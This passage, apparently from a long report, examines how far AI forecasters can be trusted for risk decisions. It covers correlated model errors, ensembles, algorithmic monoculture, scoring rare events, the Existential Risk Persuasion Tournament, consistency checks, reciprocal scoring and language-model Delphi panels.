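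Spiro's figures allow a rough estimate of how much luck contributes. Since the crowd scored 0.084, the unavoidable part of the error on these questions was probably no larger than that. The variance of the models' errors, which is the Brier score minus the square of the average bias, was about 0.16. If L is the variance due to luck, the correlation between the avoidable parts of the errors is

(r × v − L) / (v − L)

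With r = 0.77, v = 0.1625 and L = 0.084, this comes to about 0.52. If luck played a smaller part, the result would be between 0.52 and 0.77. The three models would then be equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.5 independent forecasters. The estimate assumes that the models' misjudgments were unrelated to luck, which isn't true where a model remembered the outcome.

Some of the remaining shared error arose because none of the three models could search. They all lacked news that the Metaculus crowd had read, so they would have missed the same developments. Search tools should remove part of this error, although systems that find the same articles will still share any mistakes in them. Nobody seems to have repeated Spiro's measurement on current systems with search.

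Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, citing research by Mannes and colleagues from 2014. These figures are very unlikely to be comparable. If skilled people each scored 0.12 on yes-or-no questions and 0.07 of this were luck, their errors would correlate at about 0.58 even without any shared misjudgments. The lower range probably comes from a different kind of task, such as estimating quantities, or from much weaker forecasters. A fair comparison would need individual Metaculus users' forecasts on the same 568 questions, but Spiro analysed only the crowd's combined forecast.

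### Errors on questions with known answers

Shared errors are easier to interpret on questions that already have a definite answer, because luck doesn't affect the answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating numerical quantities. Across the 105 pairs of models, the average errors on each item correlated at 0.827. A few items with extreme values inflated that figure, and measures less sensitive to such items gave 0.64 to 0.67.

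The same experiments show why asking one model many times reduces error so little. Repeated answers scattered independently around the model's typical answer, so averaging removed the scatter but left the error in the typical answer itself. Teams of 30 cut the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent and unbiased answers would have cut it by at least 74%.

Models also often make the same errors on legal exam questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't identify which one.

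Using better models may not stop AI forecasters from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, so shared correct answers didn't count as similarity. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. The paper notes that accurate models may agree more simply because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models choose those. The evidence on models from the same developer conflicts, because the small models that estimated quantities were no more alike within a family than across families.

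None of these tests involved forecasting, and small models' estimates are weak evidence of how the best systems answer a question about bird flu. But the test results make it hard to attribute Spiro's correlation to chance alone.

### Choosing models that differ

If errors overlap this much, how a model differs from the others matters to a developer as well as how accurate it is. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested this with newer models that had research to read. They took 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's spring 2025 bot tournament and collected three forecasts per question from each of five models. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained further on other forecasting questions.

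The researchers then scored all 101 ways of drawing five forecasts per question from the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To see how much each model mattered, they removed it and found the best combination without it.

| Model removed | Points lost by the best remaining team |
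|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest model to replace. GPT-5 and Gemini gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the models' probabilities directly, without using the outcomes, so shared luck can't explain this result, though it might explain part of Spiro's.

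The gain is small. On the scale used, answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, so losing 1.7 points is like giving what happened a probability of 60% instead of 60.7%. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they regard the order of the models as robust but the exact sizes as indicative. Even the order seems uncertain, since they used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to measure its advantage. Grok could have come first just by happening to be right on a few questions.

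The test was also a backtest. Every model's stated cutoff came before the tournament, but the paper limits the research material only to sources from before each question resolved, which could include sources published after the forecast date. The procedure kept every combined forecast between 5% and 95%, so the study can't show whether a varied team would help with a risk that one member puts at 2%.

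In the spring 2026 season of FutureEval, the highest-placed bot with public code finished eleventh. According to Metaculus, its developer included Grok because Grok's forecasts have a low correlation with those of the other models. No test has isolated how much Grok contributed to the bot's result.

### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

When FutureEval pooled forecasts from real competitors in spring 2026, teams of four bots did best, although the differences among teams of two to ten were well within the noise. Performance declined beyond ten bots and levelled off at around fifty. Wilson reports that in summer the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros and all 274 together scored −12.08. A score of −12.08 is equivalent to giving about 53% to the actual outcome when the Pros gave it 60%.

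Correlated errors alone can't explain this decline. If all the bots were equally good and their errors correlated at 0.77, ten would count as 1.26 independent forecasters and 274 as 1.30, so the larger team would be very slightly better. For a team to get worse as it grows, the new members must be less accurate than the old ones. FutureEval's were, because Metaculus added bots from best to worst by their scores on other questions. Each weak bot raised the members' average error by more than it raised their disagreement, so the team's error rose.

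Correlation could still have made the weak bots more harmful. The median that Metaculus uses for yes-or-no questions can stay accurate despite many bad forecasts if they err in different directions, but not if a large bloc errs in the same direction. More than a third of the spring entrants were Metaculus's own bots. If their shared prompt led many of them to the same wrong probability, they would have pulled the median toward it. Metaculus could separate the effect of correlation from that of low accuracy by drawing teams of different sizes at random from bots of similar accuracy, but it has published no such test.

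### One blind spot in many agencies

A single agency can overestimate how much evidence it has. A different problem arises when many agencies rely on the same few models, because those that share a model all make its mistakes at once. Spiro draws on a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan about this problem, "algorithmic monoculture". The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the crop if every field holds the same variety.

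Suppose twenty countries face the vaccine decision and the threat is real. An expert panel has a 30% chance of dismissing the threat, and an AI forecaster has a 10% chance. If each country has its own panel and the panels err independently, an average of six countries will go without vaccine, and the chance that all twenty will is about one in 29 billion. If all twenty rely on the same AI forecaster, an average of two will go without, but there is a 10% chance that all twenty will.

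Each country, considering only itself, is right to prefer the AI forecaster, because its risk of being caught unprepared falls from 30% to 10%. Whether the group is better off depends on how much the countries can help one another. If those with vaccine can ship doses to those without, having fourteen prepared countries every time may be better than having twenty prepared nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. If each country can protect only itself, the AI forecaster is better, at least by the expected number of unprepared countries.

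Buying from different vendors may not restore the variety, because twenty agencies with twenty different suppliers could still be relying on one underlying model. Nine of the ten leading outside developers in Metaculus's spring survey had used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts, even though they were competing for prize money and had good reason to look for an advantage the others lacked.

Human experts are not independent either. Virologists read the same journals and attend the same conferences, and a panel that talks until it agrees ends up with one opinion. Spiro cites Lorenz and colleagues, among others, for the point that merely seeing other people's predictions can make a crowd's predictions less varied and less accurate. In the example, suppose that one time in twenty a flawed but influential paper leads every panel to dismiss a real threat. The chance that all twenty countries are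 unprepared is then at least 5%, compared with 10% with the shared AI forecaster, so the human panels' advantage is much smaller than it would be if they erred independently.

The strength of the monoculture objection therefore depends on whether AI forecasters are more alike than experts in different countries, and nobody has measured both on the same questions. There are reasons to expect AI forecasters to be more alike. National panels have different data, advisers and political pressures, while two agencies that send the same question to the same model will usually get nearly the same answer. A developer can also change the model for all its users on the same day. But these arguments are based on how the systems work and don't establish how large the difference is.

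### Whether models have already influenced the crowd

The danger would be greater if human forecasters were also adopting the models' errors, because an agency couldn't use people as an independent check. To look for signs of this, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus crowd's forecast before November with its forecast after the start of February 2023.

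The crowd moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But models and crowds can both move toward the truth as evidence arrives, so Spiro also adjusted for how far each forecast had been from the eventual outcome. After that adjustment, the crowd moved 2.3% of the distance toward the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. This result is consistent with either no influence or a modest one. If the true effect were 2.3%, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time.

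The test has low power, and it also compares the crowd's movement by early 2023 with forecasts from models such as GPT-4o, which nobody on Metaculus could have consulted because they didn't exist yet. At most, Spiro could have detected the influence of an earlier chatbot, then in its first few months of public use, that happened to share those models' errors. The test has little bearing on whether people copy AI forecasts in 2026, when the Pros themselves use language models.

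In a third study, Spiro calculated the models' average bias in five subject areas and compared the pattern with the crowd's. The correlation was 0.87 for questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 for later ones. On technology questions, the models and the pre-ChatGPT crowd both overestimated the chance of Yes by 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

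That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A correlation across five points can easily arise by chance, and the change between the two periods was far from significant (p = 0.92). The resemblance may also be due to chance outcomes that affected both the models and the early crowd. About three quarters of the questions came from the earlier period, so both sets of biases were measured largely on the same outcomes. If several of the 16 early technology questions resolved No by chance, the models and the crowd would both appear biased toward Yes, and the resemblance would fade once later questions had different chance outcomes.

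Even without copying, AI forecasts may be converging with human ones. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jeddi and colleagues that more accurate models also give forecasts closer to those of human crowds. Some of this is inevitable, because good forecasters will give high probabilities to the same likely events. For the health agency, this means a better AI forecaster may improve the panel's estimate less than you would expect from its accuracy.

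### What reduces shared errors

Running the same system again is the easiest remedy, but it helps only with random variation. That variation can be large, as Murphy's five diverging runs showed, so an agency should average several runs. It shouldn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because the runs may share the same errors. Teams of 30 small models gained only 1.7%, which suggests that repetition leaves such errors in place.

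Adding models from other developers has better support, mainly from Aitchison and colleagues. Combining GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding their specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. Models from different developers may still make similar forecasts, so the agency should compare the candidates' probabilities on a few hundred open questions before choosing.

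Weighting models' forecasts unequally can work better than taking a plain average, as Douven's regression suggested. Peng and colleagues tested this on ForecastBench with 70 models. They took 1,121 pairs in which both models were weaker than the best in their group and fitted the weights on half of the shared questions. On the other half, the weighted pair matched or beat the best model in 28% of cases, compared with 6% for a plain average. Three models did slightly better than two, but adding a fourth and fifth brought no further improvement.

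Much of that gain may come from correcting a bias the models share. The weights in the successful method don't have to add up to one, so it can lower every forecast at once, which would help if all the models lean toward Yes. A method that weights log-odds can't do this, and it succeeded with only 7% of the pairs. Peng and colleagues found that correcting a single model generally didn't work as well, so combining seems to matter too. But their gains were especially common in finance, where the best models' Brier scores of 0.210 to 0.247 were close to the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%.

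Peng and colleagues may also have made the test slightly too easy. Some ForecastBench questions have several parts, such as whether two events will both happen or only the first. The main analysis split these parts at random, so weights could be fitted on one part of a question and tested on another. A more important limitation for a risk agency is that fitting weights takes hundreds of resolved questions of a similar kind.

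Using different sources of information should reduce shared errors, since systems that read the same articles will miss the same information. Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model but different search setups, and their scores were too close to distinguish. The test compared the setups with each other and didn't measure the benefit of combining them.

Developers can also give copies of one model different roles. *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) tested this in a one-person experiment that scored 4,130 forecasts and whose design was announced in advance. The five agents with different roles had a Brier score of 0.0225, against 0.0275 for five identical ones, and won on nine of the fourteen nights. But a constant forecast, which ignores the question, did as well as either team. Jozefiak blames a base rate that he had got wrong by a factor of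 fifteen.

Letting the models confer could lead them to agree on an answer that they individually disfavour. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which paired agents each picked a word and earned a reward if their words matched. Groups of agents with no individual preference reliably came to favour one word, and some groups settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured. Forecasters don't earn rewards for matching, so the result may not apply to them. Conferring can also be useful, as it apparently was for the Pros, who could read one another's forecasts and comments. An agency can keep independent forecasts and still benefit from discussion by recording every forecast before and after the models confer.

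The virologists' 20% estimate is also most useful as a check on the AI forecaster if they write it down before seeing the AI's 2%. How much weight their estimate should then get depends on how accurate the virologists and the AI each are, and on how correlated their errors are.

To address the risk that many agencies fail together, Spiro suggests that regulators could require institutions to disclose which AI tools they use in consequential forecasts. Nobody has tested whether disclosure would lead agencies to diversify. With disclosure, health agencies could at least discover that they all depend on one model, and some could then agree to keep a separate expert panel, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

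## Rare and distant risks, where few outcomes can be scored

Checking forecasters against one another, or weighting them by accuracy, requires outcomes that show who was wrong, and catastrophic risks provide very few. An event with a 1% chance will not happen 99 times in 100, regardless of what anyone forecast, and a question about 2100 won't be resolved in time to settle disagreements among people working now. The AI systems that matched skilled people in the 2026 tournaments did so mostly on events that were more likely and much closer in time.

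### How many questions it takes

Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081. The superforecasters' lead over the best model on ForecastBench in January 2026 was about 200 times that difference.

A gap that small can still make a large financial difference. If a deadlier flu strain would do $200 billion of harm, and a $1 billion vaccine purchase would prevent all of it, the purchase is worth making when the chance of spread exceeds 0.5%. An agency that believes the 0.1% won't buy the vaccine. If the true chance is 1%, the agency saves $1 billion but leaves the public exposed to an expected $2 billion of harm.

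To find out which forecaster is better, the agency would compare their scores over many such events. Each time nothing happens, the rival gains 0.000099. Each time the event occurs, the rival loses 0.0179. The difference therefore has a standard deviation of 0.0018 around an average of 0.000081, and it takes about 2,000 independent questions before that average equals two standard errors. For the Brier score, the general formula is

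questions needed = 16 × p(1 − p) / (f − p)²

where p is the true chance and f is the mistaken forecast. The table compares each mistaken forecaster with one who gives the true chance. The numbers are approximate, especially the smallest.

| True chance | Mistaken forecast | Expected loss in Brier score | Questions needed (Brier) | Questions needed (log score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 400 | 390 |
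| 20% | 2% | 0.032 | 80 | 45 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 20 | 45 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 20,000 | 11,000 |

Even with 2,000 shared questions, the difference would go undetected about half the time because of luck. Collecting that many would take FutureEval about twenty seasons, and every question would have to concern a separate 1% risk.

If the true risk is 1%, it takes a hundred times as many questions to show with the Brier score that a forecast of 0.1% is too low as to show that a forecast of 10% is too high. A tournament scored this way therefore quickly eliminates forecasters who overstate rare risks but removes few who understate them. The health agency's disagreement is easier to test. If the panel's 20% is right, about 80 comparable questions would show that the AI forecaster's 2% is too low, though the agency would still have to find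 those questions.

Counting events is more efficient than comparing scores. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance, two or more will happen about 80% of the time. If each has a 0.1% chance, two or more will happen only 4% of the time. But the agency would need 300 separate risks to which the forecaster gives the same probability, and no agency has those for pandemics.

Another scoring rule would help only a little. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study how to estimate the chance, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, that a language model produces a particular output. They reject squared error because it penalizes the same relative mistake less as the event gets rarer. Their rule penalizes relative mistakes about equally at every scale, and users can set it to penalize underestimates more than overestimates, as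 a risk agency might well want. However, they score each estimate against a known probability, and nobody ever learns the true probability of a pandemic, only whether one occurred.

Forecasts of quantities give more information per question, because testers can score a whole range of possible case counts instead of one yes-or-no threshold. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues that testing at a single familiar threshold hides serious errors. On series that grow fast and then abruptly change course, as epidemics do, it found that more capable models recognized the growth, raised their upper estimates, and did worse in the more common cases where the outcome stayed near the middle. Scoring many thresholds reveals such errors, but for thresholds that no epidemic in the test reached, testers still have only questions that resolved No.

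### Forecasts that stop at 5%

Some systems never report a probability as low as 1%. Murphy's goes no lower than 2%, and Aitchison and colleagues set a minimum of 5% so that the log score can't become infinite. With the deadlier strain, where vaccine is worth its cost if the chance of an outbreak is above 0.5%, an agency using a system with a 5% minimum would buy vaccine against every threat it asked about. If the agency added up the forecasts for 100 unrelated threats, each with a true chance of 1%, it would expect five outbreaks instead of one.

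Clipping makes sense in a tournament. Aitchison and colleagues use a scale on which perfect foresight earns 100 points. On that scale, raising a forecast from 0.1% to 5% loses about 7 points if the event doesn't happen and saves about 564 if it does. This raises the expected score if events that the system puts at 0.1% actually happen more than 1.3% of the time, which is quite possible for a system that sometimes misreads the question or relies on old news.

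Metaculus found that 38% of the winning bot makers in its autumn 2025 tournament capped their forecasts, and that capping had a 0.48 correlation with score among winners. It suggests the same reason, that one very confident mistake can erase a season's gains. So the contests that agencies might use to choose an AI forecaster reward developers for hiding how small a low probability is. A vendor could supply the uncapped forecast on request, but it will be unreliable if the developer added the cap because extreme forecasts were unreliable.

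### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on how people forecast such risks comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts a total of 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about human extinction by 2100. Participants wrote their reasons, discussed them in teams, and could earn money for persuading others.

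They disagreed most about AI. The table gives the median forecasts of superforecasters and AI experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the AI questions. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Risk from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
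| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 is 200 times as high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of argument.

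Waiting won't settle it either, because nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who thought the 0.38% and the 3% equally credible in 2022 should then favour the superforecasters' 0.38% by only 50.7 to 49.3.

Either number may also be less precise than it looks. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a separate survey of the public found that asking for odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, which is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of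 the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about these risks. About 42% of the expert sample had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the shorter-term questions, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups in the tournament, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

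Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
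| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The product of the experts' probabilities for these four outcomes is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for the experts' judgment if the questions were independent, but a single misjudgment about the pace of AI could explain the gap on all four.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes, against forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology. They may have known more about AI, or they may simply expect more change in whatever they study, which happened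 to be right only for AI.

### The habit of expecting no change

Individual participants in the tournament, including superforecasters, failed to beat either a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. According to the institute, many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. There was weak evidence that the median of many forecasts beat the "no change" rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

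Metaculus applies this lesson by instructing its own bots to lean toward the status quo. The instruction is part of a standard prompt, which Wilson prints in full. Metaculus has kept the wording largely the same since 2024. Wilson and Bash report that the best bot in early 2025 ran OpenAI's o1 model with this prompt.

The prompt performs respectably. Wilson used a program to search for better ones, and the best improved GPT-4.1's score from 15.0 to 21.5 when judged against the Metaculus crowd's forecasts, though the optimized prompts didn't help DeepSeek-R1. In live forecasting that autumn, GPT-4.1 averaged only 2.8 points a question with the optimized prompt, compared with 4.7 with the ordinary one. These experiments compare whole prompts, so they can't show how much the status-quo sentence contributes.

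Leaning toward the status quo is sensible when the deadline is close and change needs many people to act, such as a parliament passing a law by June. It also corrects the common mistake of reading a dramatic news story and forgetting how seldom such stories are followed by change.

The same habit becomes dangerous over longer periods. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. Forecasters who always say zero will have a better record than those who say 2% until a pandemic arrives, and there is an 82% chance that none arrives in the first ten years. Under the Brier score, one pandemic cancels the lead they build over 99 quiet years, so the forecasters who say 2% come out ahead in the long run, but an agency may have chosen its forecasters long before then. The chance of at least one pandemic in thirty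 years is 45%, so it would be a serious mistake to treat "no pandemic" as the safe default for the whole period.

The habit of predicting "no change" also causes trouble when things are already changing. In 2022, "no change" in AI could have meant that test scores would stay the same or that they would keep rising at the same rate. Asking a model for both forecasts would be an easy improvement, though neither would help with a sudden break from the trend.

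Suppose the instruction halves the odds that a model gives to any change. A 40% forecast becomes 25%, and if 40% was right, about 170 questions will reveal the error. A 2% forecast becomes 1%, and revealing that error takes about 3,100. Developers can therefore tune the prompt on ordinary questions, see their scores improve, and never learn what it did to the forecasts of disasters. Nor is it safe to assume that every AI forecaster errs on the low side, given the exaggerated growth forecasts in *Is Capability a Liability?*

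### A treaty at 1%

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, faced this problem when he set aside two AI forecasters' estimates of the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, which were 1% and 2.2%. His movement had recently committed much of its money and energy to such a treaty, which would rely on cryptographic checks of what data centers are doing.

His main reason was that there is little evidence on how such systems handle "long-term, society-wide, and truly weird events". He added that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have outperformed superforecasters at predicting AI, and the persuasion tournament supports that claim. The calculation above also supports him, since no existing record could show that a system's 1% forecasts are right rather than five times too low.

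But a treaty is mainly a matter of diplomacy. Two rival governments must want it, negotiate it, trust a new method of verification, and sign. Predicting benchmark scores well does little to qualify someone to judge whether they will. Generalist forecasters would consult the history of arms control, which is a good place to start. The experts' record also looks worse once hydrogen and carbon capture are included.

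Unfamiliarity makes a forecast less reliable, but not necessarily too low. If the systems can't forecast this kind of event well, the true chance could be 0.1% as easily as 5%. Alexander offers no estimate of his own and no fact about the negotiations that the systems missed. He also wants the chance to be higher. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They consider this consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when any embarrassing feedback would come much later. Their result concerns forecasts of catastrophe rather than treaties, but the temptation to look for confirming evidence is similar.

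He could also have accepted the number and kept working for a treaty. Even a 2% chance of getting one may justify a lot of work if it would greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe. The superforecasters in the tournament reasoned similarly. They put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, but still gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks.

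On balance, the case against Alexander is stronger, but it doesn't show that the forecast should have replaced his judgment. He should have started from 1–2%, written down what he thought the systems had missed, and adjusted his estimate from there. He could reasonably doubt that the chance was exactly 1%, but that doubt didn't justify ignoring the forecast.

### Checking for contradictions

When outcomes are missing, testers can at least check whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. An AI forecaster that gives the flu strain a 2% chance of spreading between people can't sensibly give a 3% chance that it spreads and kills a thousand of them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of probability into automatic tests. They measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against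 the forecaster at the stated probabilities. If the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its not happening, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero when a and b add up to 100%. When a is 50% and b is 60%, it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for failure.

Among the forecasters tested, those with fewer contradictions also had better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some rules, including those on conditional probabilities, but other rules had little predictive value. The test used ordinary questions that resolved within a few months in 2024. The forecasters ranged from small open models to OpenAI's o1-preview, so differences in general ability could explain much of the pattern, and the pattern may be weaker among the few leading systems an agency would choose from.

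With this failing mark, a forecaster can also pass despite making errors that matter a great deal for rare risks. A forecaster who gives a disaster 0.1% and "no disaster" 99% has implied two probabilities for the disaster, 0.1% and 1%, which differ tenfold. The guaranteed profit is only 0.0047, so the forecaster passes. A tester who cares about small probabilities should compare them as ratios. For example, the tester can ask separately for the chance that the strain adapts to people, the chance that it then escapes containment, and the chance of both. If the answers are 8%, 25% and 0.5%, at least one is badly wrong, because the first two imply a 2% chance of both.

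How often AI forecasters fail such checks depends on how testers ask the questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on simple checks, such as giving Bitcoin a lower chance of passing $220,000 than of passing $200,000. The outcomes in each pair belonged to the same event, which makes a contradiction easier to notice. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that systems still commonly break basic rules when they receive each question separately.

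Developers can also train for consistency, as work reviewed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) has shown, and consistency then becomes less informative about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers until they stop contradicting one another. It became more consistent by the rules they had optimized for, but not by other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* instead had the system review the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts, which improved both consistency and accuracy. That makes sense because a contradiction often means that one run found a fact another missed, and averaging the numbers doesn't recover that fact.

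If forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster that gives every disaster a probability of zero never contradicts itself. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which should eventually show whether consistency today predicts accuracy several years ahead.

### Predicting other forecasters

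Another substitute scores forecasters on how well they predict one another. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this reciprocal scoring. The organizers randomly split proven forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. A team learns within days how well it did, even if the question is about 2050. If the teams can't collude and nobody takes shortcuts, each team's best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer and assume the other team will do the same.

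The persuasion tournament used a version of this for questions beyond 2030. The forecasters who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all AI experts.

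The evidence that the lower numbers are right is weak, partly because the top fifth of the experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have scored well because they already knew how the others think.

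Reciprocal scoring is even weaker for AI forecasters. A model that has read thousands of forecasters' comments could predict what forecasters will say about a pandemic without being any better at predicting pandemics. Two teams of AI systems with the same blind spots would predict each other's forecasts well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves warn that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. An agency could use the scores to identify forecasters who understand informed opinion and answer carefully, and to weed out erratic ones, but not to find out whether informed opinion is correct.

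### Early indicators

The remaining substitute does use real outcomes, but of smaller and earlier events. Instead of waiting for a pandemic, the agency could score forecasters on whether the strain turns up in pigs this winter, which matters because human and bird flu viruses can mix there. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose choosing such events with an "evidence ratio":

evidence ratio = |average forecast if A happens − average forecast if A doesn't| / average spread among forecasters

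Suppose forecasters would put the chance of human spread at 12% if the strain reaches pigs and 2% if it doesn't, and their forecasts would vary by 4 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second. The ratio is the 10-point difference between the two forecasts divided by the average variation of 3 points, or 3.3. A World Series win for the Boston Red Sox would be a useless indicator for AI catastrophe, with a ratio near zero.

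The ratio measures how much forecasters believe an indicator matters. If they are wrong about how pandemics start, they will agree on the wrong indicators. Tests of AI panels for cyber risk have a similar limitation, since *Scalable Delphi* (2026) checks calibration by having models predict success rates on hacking benchmarks.

Indicators also can't show which of two camps is right if both expect the same things in the short run. The tournament report found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between those most and least worried about AI, according to a reader who quotes it under the institute's announcement. If one camp gives an indicator a 60% chance and the other gives it 50%, seeing it happen favours the first camp by a factor of only 1.2. Reaching odds of ten to one would take thirteen independent results of that kind, all favouring the same camp.

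A few questions are more informative. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, that would favour the experts nine to one, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters only slightly. But even if he does, that would be evidence about how fast AI advances, and people who agree on that can still disagree about whether AI will kill anyone.

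So far, the institute cannot use forecasters' success on near-term questions to judge whom to believe on distant ones. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on any of the long-run risks. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, but most of the catastrophes on that list are so unlikely that a No will hardly help the institute tell better forecasters from worse ones.

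Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect forecasters who update quickly on near-term events, in time for policy to adjust, to be more useful on extreme risks than those with a long view. The same could be true of AI forecasters. If a system reliably predicts which farms and countries the strain will reach next month, the agency can verify its reliability within a year and use the predictions to decide when to order vaccine. That record would justify trusting the system's monthly warnings. Trust in its 2% forecast for the next two years would still depend on the reasons it gives, which the virologists can check line by line.

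## AI estimates in cyber risk, epidemics, conflict and storms

In some fields, agencies can already check AI forecasts against a steady supply of outcomes. Disease modellers learn every week how many patients hospitals admitted, and hurricane forecasters learn within five days where a storm went. Cyber risk analysts never find out the true values of many of the quantities they estimate, so they have less to check forecasts against.

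### Language models as a panel of cyber experts

An insurer might want the probability that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital succeeds if the attackers have help from a capable AI model. Analysts can't get that number from past attacks, because it depends on assumptions about attackers that may not be true yet. Instead, they often use the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. Experts separately write down their estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour.

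In *Scalable Delphi*, five copies of one language model play a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each receives a written briefing and returns an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. A mediator, also a language model, summarizes the figures and main arguments without attributing them. The five then revise their estimates, and the mean or median becomes the panel's estimate.

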